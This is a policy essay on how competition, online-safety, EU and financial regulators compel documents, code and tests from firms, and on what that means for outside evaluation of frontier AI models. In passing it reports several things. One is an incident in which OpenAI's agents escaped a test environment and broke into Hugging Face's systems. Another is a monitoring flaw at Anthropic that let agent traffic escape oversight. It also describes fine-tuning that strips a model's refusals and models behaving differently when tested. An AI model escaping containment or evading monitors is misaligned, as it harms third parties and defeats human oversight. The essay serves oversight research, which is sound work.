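# Regulators' powers to inspect and test algorithms, and what they offer as precedents for access to frontier AI models

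## What regulators can inspect and what testing a frontier model requires

Several regulators have legal powers to examine the algorithms that private companies run. Depending on the statute, they can demand documents and source code, order a company to run a test, watch a system operate, appoint an outside expert at the company's expense, or open the company's data to academic researchers. Legislators and supervisors designed these powers for search engines, social networks, app stores and banks. Governments now face a similar problem with frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, developed by a handful of companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Most outside testing of these models still depends on the developer's consent, so the older powers are the nearest working examples of compulsory access.

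### The regulators and the harms they guard against

The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the UK's competition regulator, applies the digital markets rules in the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 only to firms it has designated as having "strategic market status" in a digital activity such as internet search or app distribution. The CMA's *Summary of digital markets competition regime guidance* (2024) sets a high bar for designation: turnover above £25 billion worldwide or £1 billion in the UK, substantial and entrenched market power, and a position of strategic significance. The rules are aimed at firms so large that customers cannot easily leave them, which lets the firms impose unfair terms on customers or hold back competitors.

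Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, enforces the Online Safety Act 2023. The Act covers search engines and services where people see what other users post. Companies must assess and reduce the risk that users will encounter illegal content or that children will encounter harmful content.

The EU's Digital Services Act puts its heaviest duties on "very large platforms", which are online platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated as having at least 45 million monthly EU users, about a tenth of the population. The Commission enforces those duties. Each member state also appoints a Digital Services Coordinator, an independent authority that supervises the services established in its country. The coordinator in a platform's home country decides whether researchers may receive the platform's non-public data. The law targets "systemic risks". The European Centre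 for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025) list these risks, which include the spread of illegal content and damage to elections, fundamental rights, public health and the well-being of minors.

Bank supervisors were examining banks' models long before these laws existed. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency do this in the US, and the Prudential Regulation Authority, part of the Bank of England, does it in the UK. They use banking law together with guidance on "model risk", the risk that a bank loses money because a model is wrong or staff misuse it. A bank whose model understates its likely losses may hold too little capital and fail.

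### Three different things to inspect

A ranking algorithm orders posts, videos or products for a particular user, often by predicting what that user will click or watch. The harm shows up across many people's feeds, so an inspector needs to know what the service showed to whom, which outsiders rarely know. *Transparency mechanisms for social media recommender algorithms* (2025), published on the OECD's AI policy site, reports that there is very little public information about how these systems affect users. Still, an inspector can ask a fairly narrow question, such as what share of the videos recommended to accounts of thirteen-year-olds concerned self-harm.

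Bank models are narrower again, and their predictions can eventually be checked against what happened. A credit risk model estimates the probability that a borrower will default within a year, and a year later the bank knows who did. A market risk model might estimate that a trading portfolio will lose more than £10 million on only one day in a hundred. Over 250 trading days, the bank should then see two or three losses above that amount. A supervisor who counts twelve can be almost certain that the model is wrong.

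A frontier model responds to whatever a user types, so there is no single output to check, and people keep finding uses that its developer never listed. Developers also train the model to refuse some requests, so its ordinary behavior doesn't show everything it is able to do. The risk begins before launch, because developers first use their newest models inside the company to write code and run research.

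### Levels of access

Methods for inspecting algorithms are older than the debate about frontier models. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Technical methods for regulatory inspection of algorithmic systems in social media platforms* (2021), written with Ofcom in mind while the Online Safety Act was still a draft bill, described six:

- code audits, in which auditors read the software;
- user surveys;
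- scraping audits, in which a program collects what the website displays;
- API audits, which draw data through a programming interface that the platform provides;
- sock-puppet audits, in which programs pose as users;
- crowd-sourced audits, in which real users record what they see.

Only the code audit examines the system's internals. The other five observe the system from outside, which suits questions about what users see. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) brought software testing's terms for depth of access to AI auditing. Black-box access lets a tester only send inputs and see outputs. White-box access lets the tester inspect the model's internals. Grey-box access lies between the two, and "outside-the-box" access covers documents, data and code from the model's development.

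One question shows what each level adds: can a person with no training in biology get help from this model that would bring them closer to a biological weapon?

Documents are the easiest thing to obtain. An evaluator can learn from them which biological topics the training data covered, what safeguards the company installed and what its own tests found, but not whether the safeguards work. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed reporting standard, points out that many companies' model reports say too little about how the tests were run or how the results shaped the company's judgement. Even an accurate description of the training data can mislead a reader about what a model can do. OpenAI cut several biology-related datasets by about half when it trained gpt-oss, a model that it released in 2025 for anyone to download, but gpt-oss did about as well on biology tests as an OpenAI model trained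 without that cut, according to OpenAI's *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025).

Recorded outputs are logs of what people asked and what the model replied. An evaluator can use them to check whether users ask about pathogens and whether the model's refusals hold. But a log contains only the questions that people happened to ask, and the company usually chooses the extract. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) gives some idea of how far an evaluator must then trust the company. Goyal, Cen and Ho trained 1,500 small classifiers and simulated a developer who answers a query with the model's response to a different input. A detector given only the final yes-or-no predictions did no better than chance at spotting the substitution, however many queries it learned from. It improved only with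 deeper access to the classifier. The same trick would work on live queries that pass through a company's own interface.

With live queries, the evaluator chooses the questions. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) distinguishes automated tests, probing by experts ("red-teaming"), and uplift trials, which compare people who have a model with people who lack one. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports an uplift trial with 57 biology novices, who had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Novices with access to several 2025 models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The novices with model access also beat experts on three of the four test sets that had expert scores. Despite the models' safeguards, 89.6% of participants reported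 little difficulty in getting sensitive information. The tasks were done on a computer, so the trial does not show whether the same people would succeed in a laboratory.

Querying a model can show that it gives dangerous help, but is a much less reliable way to show that it can't. On one set of free-response biology questions, the released gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, and an evaluator could not tell refusal from ignorance by the score alone. A model that recognises a test may also behave differently during it. Querying a "helpful-only" version, one without the training to refuse, solves part of the problem. This is still black-box access, but the developer has to supply that version.

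The Ada Lovelace Institute found that auditing source code is useful for learning what engineers intended and what quantity a system optimises, but poor at revealing the system's effects. It also noted that individual engineers at large companies rarely understand the whole codebase. Code reveals even less about a frontier model's biological knowledge, because the model acquired that knowledge in training and stores it in its weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves. Code can, however, show how the safeguards around the model fit together. In March 2026 a staff member of METR, an independent evaluation organisation, spent three weeks testing part of the system with which Anthropic monitors its internal AI agents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports one flaw from that visit, in which changing a single setting made the system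 misclassify agent traffic, so that the traffic would probably escape monitoring. METR considered the flaw very hard to spot without knowing Anthropic's infrastructure. A gap in a filter for biology questions could be hard to spot for the same reason.

Access to the weights lets an evaluator change the model. Wallace and colleagues gave gpt-oss further training (fine-tuning) that rewarded it for complying with unsafe requests, until it refused almost none. They then trained it on biology problems with access to a web browser. The altered model passed the human expert baseline on the questions where the released version had scored zero, but it still fell short of experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. Queries to the released model could not have shown that its refusals hid this ability, or that the ability had a limit, at least with the methods OpenAI tried.

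Evaluators can do all of this without taking a copy of the model's weights. Casper and colleagues describe "de facto white-box" access, in which evaluators run any procedure they choose on a model that stays on the developer's servers.

The deepest level is the internal state, the numbers that the model computes while it works on a reply. In principle, testers could use these to tell whether a model that claims not to know an answer does know it. Goyal and colleagues trained lie detectors on four large language models and scored them by the probability that a detector ranks a random lie above a random honest reply, so guessing would score 0.5. Detectors given 3,000 transcripts but no access to the internal state averaged 0.90. Those given one internal layer and only 100 transcripts averaged 0.92, and those given one layer and 3,000 transcripts averaged 0.98. All of those lies came from models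 instructed to deceive. When the researchers tried new kinds of lie, including a model denying that it knows the answer to a question from a user with a stated harmful purpose, the average for the best-resourced detectors fell from 0.99 to 0.67. Such detectors are not yet reliable enough to clear a model of having dangerous biological knowledge.

Each level also needs people and computing power. For their worst-case estimate, Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. A regulator repeating the exercise would need similar skills and a similar computing budget. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) estimate that a basic audit of a frontier developer would cost roughly $300,000 to $600,000 and a more thorough one $1 million or more, though they call these figures very uncertain.

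### How much access evaluators need, and how much they get

Casper and colleagues argued that outputs alone cannot support strong claims about safety, because nobody can try more than a small fraction of the possible inputs. Later that year, *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argued that queries show how the system really behaves and work on any kind of model, while overly broad access can expose trade secrets or help attackers. It therefore treats black-box access as the minimum that every auditor should have. The two positions are compatible, but they give a legislator different starting points.

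More recent work tries to say which access fits which purpose. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, treat access to the model, information about it and time as separate things, and combine them into three levels:

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Black-box, including a helpful-only version and the model's written reasoning | Minimal | At least 20 business days |
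| 2 | Grey-box, including fine-tuning and word probabilities | Substantial | At least 20 business days |
| 3 | White-box | Comprehensive | More than 20 business days |

They match these levels to the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which calls for developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term. Access in practice lagged well behind. As of January 2026, they knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box methods on a closed frontier model, and in 2025 outside evaluators had about a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The labels are also unsettled. Fine-tuning counts as grey-box access in this scheme, but Casper and colleagues treat it as white-box access, so a law that ordered only "white-box access" would invite a dispute.

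Researchers disagree about whether a regulator that is refused one kind of access can compensate with more of another. Charnock and colleagues doubt it, because queries may not reveal a planted backdoor however many documents the evaluator has read. Goyal and colleagues are more hopeful and describe an "exchange rate" between access, data and computing power. When they tested whether a classifier treats two groups alike, more queries and a larger detector helped more than access to the internals. For catching manipulated answers and lies, that access mattered most, although for lies nearly all the benefit came from the first internal layer. I would not generalize far from these results, because two of the three experiments used tiny classifiers with five inputs, and "compute" meant the size of the detector, which is little guide to the cost of testing a frontier model.

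In practice, outside testing of frontier models still depends on developers' consent. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three outside researchers investigated the incident for six days at OpenAI's offices. According to Goyal and colleagues, they worked from seven questions agreed in advance, could not query the main model involved, and had to let OpenAI redact any non-public information from their report. In September, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to host "embedded" evaluators with access like that of employees. Charnock and colleagues want such arrangements to run continuously and produce detailed public reports at least every quarter. But the companies still set the terms of what they promised, and *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*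 (2026) warns that independent evaluation still depends on the goodwill of a few developers. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) also finds little consensus on the protocols and scope of evaluations, or on what should follow from the results.

### Six questions to ask of any inspection power

A statute can settle the terms of access that developers now negotiate case by case. Six questions identify those terms, whether the power belongs to a competition authority, a bank supervisor or the European Commission, which can evaluate general-purpose AI models under Article 92 of the EU AI Act. The same questions apply to the voluntary access that companies give government testing institutes.

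1. **What triggers it?** Some powers need a suspected breach, while others allow routine checks. A narrow trigger can miss serious events. The Hugging Face break-in did not set off mandatory reporting under California's frontier AI law, because the law defines a "critical safety incident" mainly by death, injury or catastrophic risk.
2. **Who runs the test?** The regulator, the company or an outside expert may do it. Whoever designs the questions and works the system largely determines what the test can find.
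3. **How deep does the access go?** A right to "information" may yield documents and logs but no helpful-only version, no fine-tuning and no view of the internal state.
4. **When can the regulator use it?** For a frontier model the useful moment may come before release, or even before the company starts using the model internally. The length of access matters too.
5. **How does it keep secrets safe?** Model weights and detailed biological results are dangerous in the wrong hands. Bank supervision offers one model: during on-site inspections by the European Central Bank, the bank provides a lockable room and read-only access to its systems.
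6. **What follows refusal?** A voluntary evaluator can complain or walk away. Brundage and colleagues would have auditors draw adverse inferences when a company withholds access without good reason. A regulator may be able to impose a fine or seek a court order, but neither produces the missing test result.

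## Demands for documents, data and source code

Most inspections start with a written demand for information. In UK law this is an information notice, a binding order to provide, obtain or generate information, and under the EU's Digital Services Act it is a request for information. Regulators can use these demands to get source code and an explanation of how an algorithm works. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority can also make a company keep records it would not otherwise keep.

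### The CMA's information notice

Under section 69 of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, the Competition and Markets Authority can demand information without suspecting a breach. It only has to consider the information relevant to its digital markets functions, and it can send a notice while still deciding whether to use its other powers. The section came into force on 1 January 2025.

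A notice can go to any person, even though the regime's conduct rules bind only designated firms. The CMA's *Digital markets competition regime guidance* (2024) lists competitors, customers, complainants and suppliers among the possible recipients. An investigator looking into an app store could ask a small developer for its emails with the store's operator, then compare them with what the operator has told the investigator. The power also covers information that a company keeps abroad.

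"Information" includes draft and final documents, data, code, algorithms, estimates, forecasts and explanations. For electronic documents it includes metadata, such as the author and the date of each change. Section 69 also lets the CMA require a recipient to do more than hand over what it has:

- **Generate information.** The CMA's example is a firm that has to combine its financial figures in a way that it doesn't use internally.
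- **Collect or keep information that it would not otherwise collect or keep.** If a search company deleted the results of its ranking experiments after 30 days, the CMA could tell it to stop.
- **Account for gaps.** If something is missing, the recipient must state, as far as it knows, where the information is and why the CMA hasn't received it.

The CMA can also ask how a firm's algorithmic code has changed over time, including through version control, the software engineers use to record each edit. This is useful because many complaints about algorithms concern a change. If a price-comparison site lost half of its search traffic on 3 March, an investigator could look up what the search engine's engineers altered in the days before, which a copy of the current code would not show.

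The CMA can also use a notice to order the firm to run a test, under section 69(5). If the firm is designated or under investigation for a breach, the CMA can require it to name a senior manager responsible for compliance.

The CMA cannot demand communications protected by legal privilege, such as a lawyer's advice to the company. It also cannot force anyone to give an answer that amounts to admitting an infringement, although it can ask about facts and demand existing documents. This second limit affects how investigators word questions about an algorithm. They can ask a company to list every change to its ranking system since January, but asking it to explain why it demoted its rivals comes close to demanding an admission.

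### The duty to preserve evidence

Section 80 prohibits people from destroying, falsifying or concealing relevant information without a reasonable excuse, to stop companies from deleting it before the CMA demands it. The duty applies without an order from the CMA. It covers anyone who knows or suspects that an investigation into a breach, or into harm to competition, is under way or likely. It also covers a firm that knows the CMA is considering whether to designate it, and a designated firm that has to produce a compliance report.

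The CMA reads this duty broadly. In its view, a firm can know enough for the duty to apply once the CMA has begun informal talks with it about possible non-compliance. The firm should then suspend routine deletion, and the CMA is unlikely to accept an automatic deletion programme as an excuse. This affects companies whose staff discuss product changes in chat channels that erase messages after a few weeks.

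Because section 80 depends on what people know, a company that does not suspect an investigation and has no compliance report to write can keep deleting records. The CMA can close that gap with a section 69 notice ordering the company to keep specific records, but only if it works out in advance which records it will want.

### Ofcom's notices and the Digital Services Act

Ofcom has a similar power under section 100 of the Online Safety Act 2023. It can demand information by notice from the provider of a regulated service, or from anyone else who appears to have it or to be able to generate it. The notice must say why Ofcom wants the information, which section 69 does not expressly require of the CMA. But the Online Safety Act has no general counterpart to section 80. Destroying information to keep it from Ofcom becomes an offence only once Ofcom has asked for it in a notice, and by then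 a company may have suspected an investigation for months.

The Digital Services Act spreads the same ground over several provisions, all of which apply to very large platforms:

- **Article 40(1)** entitles the Commission, or the coordinator in the platform's home country, to the data it needs to assess compliance. It must give reasons and allow a reasonable time.
- **Article 40(3)** requires the platform to explain the design, logic, functioning and testing of its algorithms, including its recommender systems.
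- **Article 67** lets the Commission request information about a suspected infringement from the platform, or from other businesses that may know about it, such as the platform's auditors.
- **Article 72** lets the Commission order access to databases and algorithms, along with explanations of them. The Commission can also order the platform to retain documents.

The UK statutes have no exact equivalent of Article 40(3), though UK regulators can also ask for explanations in a notice. Because Article 40(3) covers "testing", a platform must explain the experiments it ran on its own users, which are often the best evidence of what a ranking change did. The quality of an explanation depends on how well the engineers giving it know the codebase.

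Under Article 67, the Commission can request information through a "simple request" or a formal decision. It can fine a company for answering a simple request misleadingly, but not for ignoring it. If it issues a decision, it can fine the company for either, and the company can challenge the decision before the EU's Court of Justice.

The Commission has favored the milder form, the simple request. In December 2025 it fined X, formerly Twitter, €120 million over its blue "verified" checkmarks, its advertising archive and its treatment of researchers. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025) lists six requests to X between October 2023 and June 2025, all of them simple. X answered each one, though its answer to the fourth arrived in five letters over seven weeks. The Commission also interviewed people and ran its own tests on X's interface, so it did not have to rely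 on X's answers alone.

### The demands to X about its recommender system

The Commission also applied these powers to an algorithm in a separate part of the X case. In December 2023 it opened an investigation into, among other things, whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks its service creates. On 17 January 2025 it made three further demands about X's recommender system, which chooses the posts that users see. EU Reporter reproduced the Commission's statement, and eucrim's *Overview of the Latest Developments on the DSA* gives the same terms and dates.

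X had to hand over internal documentation on its recommender system, and on any recent changes to it, within 29 days, by 15 February 2025.

A retention order required X to preserve internal documents about future changes to the design and functioning of its recommender algorithms from 17 January to 31 December 2025, unless the investigation ended sooner. Without such an order, an investigator who receives a description of a system in February may be unable to find out what the company changed in June.

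The Commission also asked for access to some of X's commercial APIs, the interfaces through which paying customers draw data from the platform. *European Commission seeks more information from X on algorithms* (Armangau, 2025) reported that the Commission wanted to examine content moderation and how accounts go viral. This access let the Commission collect evidence on what the system did without relying on X's description. As announced, none of the three demands explicitly included source code.

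The investigation outlasted the original retention order, which the Commission extended in January 2026 to the end of the year and applied to documents about Grok, the chatbot built into X. The extension came amid an outcry over sexualised images that X users had made with Grok. GDN Online's *EU Commission has ordered X to retain all Grok documents* quotes the Commission's spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, describing the order: "keep your internal documents, don't get rid of them".

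On 26 January the Commission opened a new investigation into Grok and widened its existing one into X's recommender (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The wider investigation covers X's switch to a recommender based on Grok, according to the Law Society Gazette's *X faces probe over Grok roll-out in EU* (2026). X had therefore begun replacing the system the Commission had asked about a year earlier. The statement carried by IT-Online listed further requests for information, interviews and inspections as possible next steps.

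By early December 2026, nearly three years after the investigation began, the Commission had announced no finding on X's recommender. The demands have preserved evidence, but nothing public shows how much X handed over or whether it was useful. A recommender case can get further under the same Act. On 6 November 2026 the Commission reached a preliminary view that TikTok's "For You" feed breaks the Act by drawing users into "rabbit holes" of similar and sometimes harmful videos (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*).

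Another weakness of company documents is that the company decides what they cover. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, examined the three annual risk reports that X has produced under the Act. None of them mentioned Grok, although X had built it into the platform. One report classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle still treated the Grok investigation as undecided on 3 December 2026. A regulator that relied on those reports would also have overlooked Grok, so it needs the power to ask for information the company never thought to record.

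### How regulators protect what they receive

Companies are more willing to hand over secrets if they trust the regulator to keep them. In the UK, that trust rests largely on criminal law. Part 9 of the Enterprise Act 2002 forbids anyone to disclose information that the CMA obtained through its functions, except through one of the statute's "gateways", such as the owner's consent or a criminal prosecution. Section 393 of the Communications Act 2003 does much the same for information about a business that Ofcom obtains. Breaking either rule is an offence punishable by up to two years in prison. In the EU, the Digital Services Act binds the Commission and national authorities to professional secrecy.

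If a regulator accuses a company based on a rival's confidential data, it must, in fairness, let somebody on the company's side examine that data. The CMA says it would consider a confidentiality ring or a data room in such cases. A confidentiality ring is a group of named people, usually outside lawyers and economists, who may see the material if they promise not to share it with their client. In a data room, they read it under supervision and leave it there.

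In the X case, the Commission opened a data room on its own premises for five working days in August 2024, from 9:00 to 18:00. X's outside advisers, but not its own staff, could read the Commission's whole file there without redactions. The advisers then wrote a report, which the Commission checked for business secrets before passing it to X. The advisers complained that the arrangement seriously compromised X's right to defend itself and asked for copies that X could read directly. The Commission released 33 documents at the end of August and rejected all but one of the other requests in September.

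That data room protected other people's secrets from X, and the same design could protect an AI developer's secrets from everyone except a few inspectors. Legal markings offer weaker protection. The Commission's decision against X is labelled "Sensitive" and carries instructions to store it encrypted, but by January 2026 a copy was on the website of the US House Judiciary Committee. The Commission may not have been the source, since X had also received the decision.

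### The fight over trading firms' source code

The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures and other derivatives, tried and failed to get routine access to trading firms' source code. By the mid-2010s, computer programs were placing a large share of the orders in derivatives markets, and a faulty program can flood an exchange with orders in seconds. In December 2015 the CFTC proposed Regulation Automated Trading (Regulation AT). According to Davis Polk's *CFTC Withdraws Reg AT Proposal*, the proposal would have required many algorithmic trading firms to keep a repository of their source code that CFTC staff could inspect without a subpoena.

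Supporters saw the code as one more business record. At the CFTC's 2015 meeting on the proposal, Commissioner Giancarlo asked whether source code, as a firm's intellectual property, deserved a higher standard such as a subpoena. Vince McGonagle, who ran the CFTC's market oversight division, replied by pointing to the investigative rights the agency already had under its record-keeping rule (DSG, 2015). Supporters also argued for fairness between traders. FIA (2016), the futures industry's trade association, quoted one as saying that "nobody should be able to hide behind their machines". A human trader can be asked why they placed an order, whereas a firm whose program placed it can only point to the program.

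The industry answered that source code is unlike other records because it is central to the business. *Flash Crash Fears Subvert Trade Secret Protection of Source Code* (Crowell Trade Secrets Trends, 2016) described it as usually an automated trader's most valuable asset and a fiercely guarded trade secret. The article also stressed that a firm can challenge a subpoena. If staff could request the code without one, the firm would have to hand it over before it could contest the demand.

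The CFTC tried to compromise with a revised proposal, *Regulation Automated Trading* (2016), which the commissioners approved by two votes to one. It would have let staff obtain code only through a subpoena or a "special call", and the commissioners would have had to vote on either, as the law firm Cadwalader (2016) explained. FIA still questioned the special call process. A vote by commissioners is a check inside the agency, while a subpoena lets the firm take the dispute to a judge.

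In June 2020 the CFTC, now with different members, voted three to two to withdraw the whole plan, with Rostin Behnam and Dan Berkovitz dissenting. By then it had received 100 comment letters over three rounds. The CFTC's *Regulation Automated Trading; Withdrawal* (2020) rejected compelling firms to produce source code without a subpoena. The chairman, Heath Tarbert, called the source code provision the most problematic part of the plan. Commissioner Brian Quintenz described it as a "likely unconstitutional" overreach, according to FIA.

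The CFTC proposed three principles in place of Regulation AT. Exchanges would have to make rules to prevent and contain disruptions from electronic trading, apply risk controls to all electronic orders, and report significant disruptions. Tarbert argued that exchanges understand these risks better than the regulator, and that a fixed list of controls from 2015 would already have been out of date.

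The CFTC could still get source code with a subpoena, so the dispute was mainly about who decides on a demand and whether the firm can object first. The CMA's section 69 notice needs no court approval, so Parliament accepted in 2024 roughly what the CFTC had rejected four years earlier. Since many frontier developers are American, a US law modelled on section 69 would probably meet the same objections. Letting firms challenge a demand before a judge might answer some of them, but it would cause delay.

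### What carries over to AI developers

Regulators could usefully demand version histories from AI developers. What users call a model is a combination of weights, standing instructions, filters and tools, and the company can change any of these without changing the product's name. An evaluator who tested a model in May needs to know whether people are using the same version in July. A demand modelled on section 69 could require a dated record of every change to the weights and the safeguards around them. For a flaw like the one METR found in Anthropic's monitoring system, the record would show when someone changed the setting that caused it and how long the gap in monitoring lasted.

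The developer could also keep old versions of the weights. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, so a hundred saved versions would need 200 terabytes. Storing that much data would be a small cost for a company that trains such models.

A duty to preserve evidence may matter even more. When AI agents misbehave, the evidence is in logs of their actions and staff messages about them, and routine deletion can destroy both. The Commission's retention order for Grok shows that a regulator can already require a company to keep documents about a chatbot, at least when the chatbot is part of a very large platform. A duty like the one in section 80 would start earlier, as soon as a developer suspected an investigation.

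Preserving logs can also put users' privacy at risk, because logs contain their private conversations. In May 2025 a US court hearing the *New York Times*'s copyright case ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, and OpenAI objected that this broke its privacy promises to users. An order could reduce the problem by covering the agents' actions inside the company and leaving out ordinary customers' chats.

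Powers to demand source code are a poor precedent for access to frontier AI models. X published the code for its "For You" feed on 20 January 2026. PPC Land's *Europe confronts X over Grok risks* reports that the new system drops hand-written features and relies on a machine-learning model's predictions. The code for an older system might have included a line that made a reply count for more than a like, but most of that weighting now depends on numbers the model learned from data, and reading the code does not reveal their effects. Six days after X published the code, the Commission widened its investigation to include the new recommender.

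A frontier model is an extreme case of this, so Article 40(3)'s demand for an explanation of testing is more useful. A regulator could ask for every dangerous-capability test the developer ran, including any left out of its public report, and for details of elicitation, meaning how the developer tried to get the model to show everything it can do. The duty to explain an algorithm's "logic" is harder to satisfy, because developers often cannot explain why their model gave a particular answer.

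Handing over model weights raises a security problem that these laws were not written to address. The CMA's definition of information extends to "information in any other form", which seems broad enough to include weights, and its guidance gives uploading to a secure server as an example of how a firm might deliver data. That is sensible for most data. A thief who steals a search engine's ranking code still lacks its index and its users, and stolen trading code loses value once the firm changes its strategy. But a thief with a frontier model's weights and enough hardware has a working copy that no court order can recover, and can train away its refusals, as OpenAI's researchers did with gpt-oss.

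Confidentiality law does little to prevent the theft of model weights. The two-year sentence deters officials and advisers from talking, but the people most likely to steal weights are hackers, some working for foreign governments. Hackers have breached a regulator before. In 2017 the US Securities and Exchange Commission disclosed that intruders had broken into its company filing system the previous year and might have traded on what they found. Part 9 also protects a company's information only while the company exists. That is reasonable for trade secrets, which matter little once their owner has gone, but not for dangerous models, which could still do harm after their developer goes bankrupt.

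It is safer for the weights to stay with the developer. Article 72 already refers to "access to" algorithms, so inspectors could work on the developer's own machines, much as X's advisers worked in the Commission's data room. Section 69, by contrast, refers to "giving" information to the CMA, which can use the Act's separate power to enter a firm's premises and use its equipment only after the firm has failed to comply. Under section 69, the CMA could still avoid taking the weights by ordering the firm to run a specified test on them and hand over the results.

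## Orders to run a test the regulator designs

A company's records cover only what somebody there has already looked into. A search company may know exactly how a ranking change affected its advertising revenue but not how it affected rival shopping sites. The CMA and Ofcom can fill such gaps with a compelled test, which is a test that a regulator orders a company to perform. The regulator decides what to measure, and the company's engineers normally run the test on the company's systems.

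### The CMA's power

Section 69(5) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 lets the CMA use an information notice to order the recipient to perform a specified demonstration or test, or to change how it treats some or all of its users or potential users. The CMA can give either order only to obtain or generate information, so it needs other powers to require a permanent change to a product.

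The CMA's guidance gives examples of both. A firm might have to demonstrate how an algorithm operates, or run field trials of its algorithms and report the outcomes. The CMA might also make a firm vary its conduct to find out how "choice architecture", the way a product presents options, affects what people choose. An example of choice architecture is a screen that asks people to pick a browser when they set up a phone.

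Suppose the CMA wants to know whether such a screen would lead more people to use rival browsers. It could order a phone company to show the screen to 10,000 randomly chosen new customers and set up phones for another 10,000 in the usual way. If 11% of the first group and 8% of the second were using a rival browser a month later, the screen would have raised the rivals' share by about 3 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 2.2 to 3.8 points. The CMA could attribute the difference to the screen because customers were assigned at random. If the company had never shown anyone a choice screen, the CMA could not have learned this from the company's internal documents.

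The CMA says it may order tests to understand a system well enough to judge compliance, to gather evidence about a suspected harm, or to see whether one of its own interventions works. It will first consider whether the test will provide important evidence, whether it is feasible, and whether it is proportionate. Feasibility depends on whether the firm already has the infrastructure to run the test reliably and whether the test can have a clear method and measures of success. To judge proportionality, the CMA may look at the time and resources the test would need from both the firm and itself.

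The CMA also expects to send the firm a draft of the notice and discuss it with them before issuing it. The Act does not require these steps. They are CMA policy, and the guidance lets the CMA depart from its usual approach if it has a reasonable justification.

### Amazon's objections

The CMA consulted on a draft of this guidance in 2024. Amazon's response that July called the testing powers "extremely interventionist" and complained that they were added to the bill late and received less scrutiny than the rest of it. It also argued that the powers go beyond what the European Commission can do under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large platforms. Amazon worried most about live tests on customers, because nobody knows the outcome in advance. A badly designed test could make customers lose trust in a firm, or change without warning a service that other businesses depend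 on.

Amazon asked the CMA to accept several limits:

- It should order tests only when its other powers had proved insufficient. For an algorithm, it could already ask for the code, the firm's past experiments and the documents explaining the design.
- It should test only designated firms, and only the activity for which it had designated them.
- It should consult the firm on the design of the test. Amazon said that a beta test typically takes several months to design and implement, and then several weeks to collect enough data.
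- It should state at the start which results would raise competition concerns, which would not, and why.

The CMA's *Summary of responses to the consultation* answers respondents as a group and makes some concessions. The draft said that the CMA "is likely to consider" the three factors, and the final version says that it "will consider" them. The CMA also made a firm commitment to share test notices in draft, though it declined to promise this for ordinary information requests because it has to meet statutory deadlines. It refused to make tests a last resort or to confine them to designated firms, because the Act contains no such limits. In principle, the CMA can therefore order a company it has not designated to run a test early in an inquiry.

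Amazon was right that existing evidence is often quicker to get. Large platforms constantly run A/B tests, which compare how randomly chosen users respond to two versions of a product, and the CMA should not order a six-month trial that duplicates one of them. But a firm designs its experiments around its own interests and has little reason to measure harm to its competitors. Amazon also warned that tests reveal little about how customers behave in the long run or how other businesses respond, but this is just as true of the firm's past experiments, so it is a poor reason to prefer them.

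Amazon's best proposal was to state outcomes in advance, but the final guidance does not adopt it. Medical researchers register the main outcome of a trial before it starts, so that they cannot pick a more flattering one afterwards. A similar rule would stop the CMA from reinterpreting an inconvenient result and a firm from disputing the measure after doing badly. The drawback is that the firm's own staff run the test, and they can aim for the pass mark if they know it. The CMA could avoid this by writing down its criteria beforehand and disclosing them only with the results.

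### How Ofcom orders a test

Ofcom's power to order tests is less explicit than the CMA's. Section 100 of the Online Safety Act lets Ofcom require people to generate information, but doesn't expressly say that this includes performing a test. Ofcom's *Online Safety Information Powers Guidance* (2025) infers the power from section 100(3), which covers remote viewing (watching a system or test from a distance in real time) and mentions tests "of a kind required under subsection (1)". That phrase would make little sense if subsection (1) did not let Ofcom require tests, so the inference looks sound. Anyone drafting a new law could still prevent argument over the power by copying the CMA's express wording.

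Ofcom's power is also narrower than the CMA's. Section 100 does not mention requiring a company to treat some users differently, so it gives a weaker basis for ordering an experiment like the choice-screen one. The Act requires any notice to be proportionate to the use Ofcom will make of the information.

Ofcom typically sets the parameters of the test in the notice. These could include which version of a system to test, what to feed into it and what to record. Ofcom generally discusses them with the company first, often by sending it a draft notice. It does not expect to order open-ended or continuous tests, because it limits a test's duration to what is necessary and proportionate. But it may order the same test again later, for example to check whether a company has fixed a problem.

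The choice of test data caused more dispute. Ofcom may supply the dataset itself, and is more likely to do so when it wants to know how well a company's technology detects a particular kind of illegal content. It would send the files in advance through a secure system, possibly with a password. Ofcom may instead require the company to build a dataset from its own service to Ofcom's criteria, such as a representative sample of users from certain demographic groups. It would do this when it cannot assemble suitable data itself, as with posts that break a company's terms of service.

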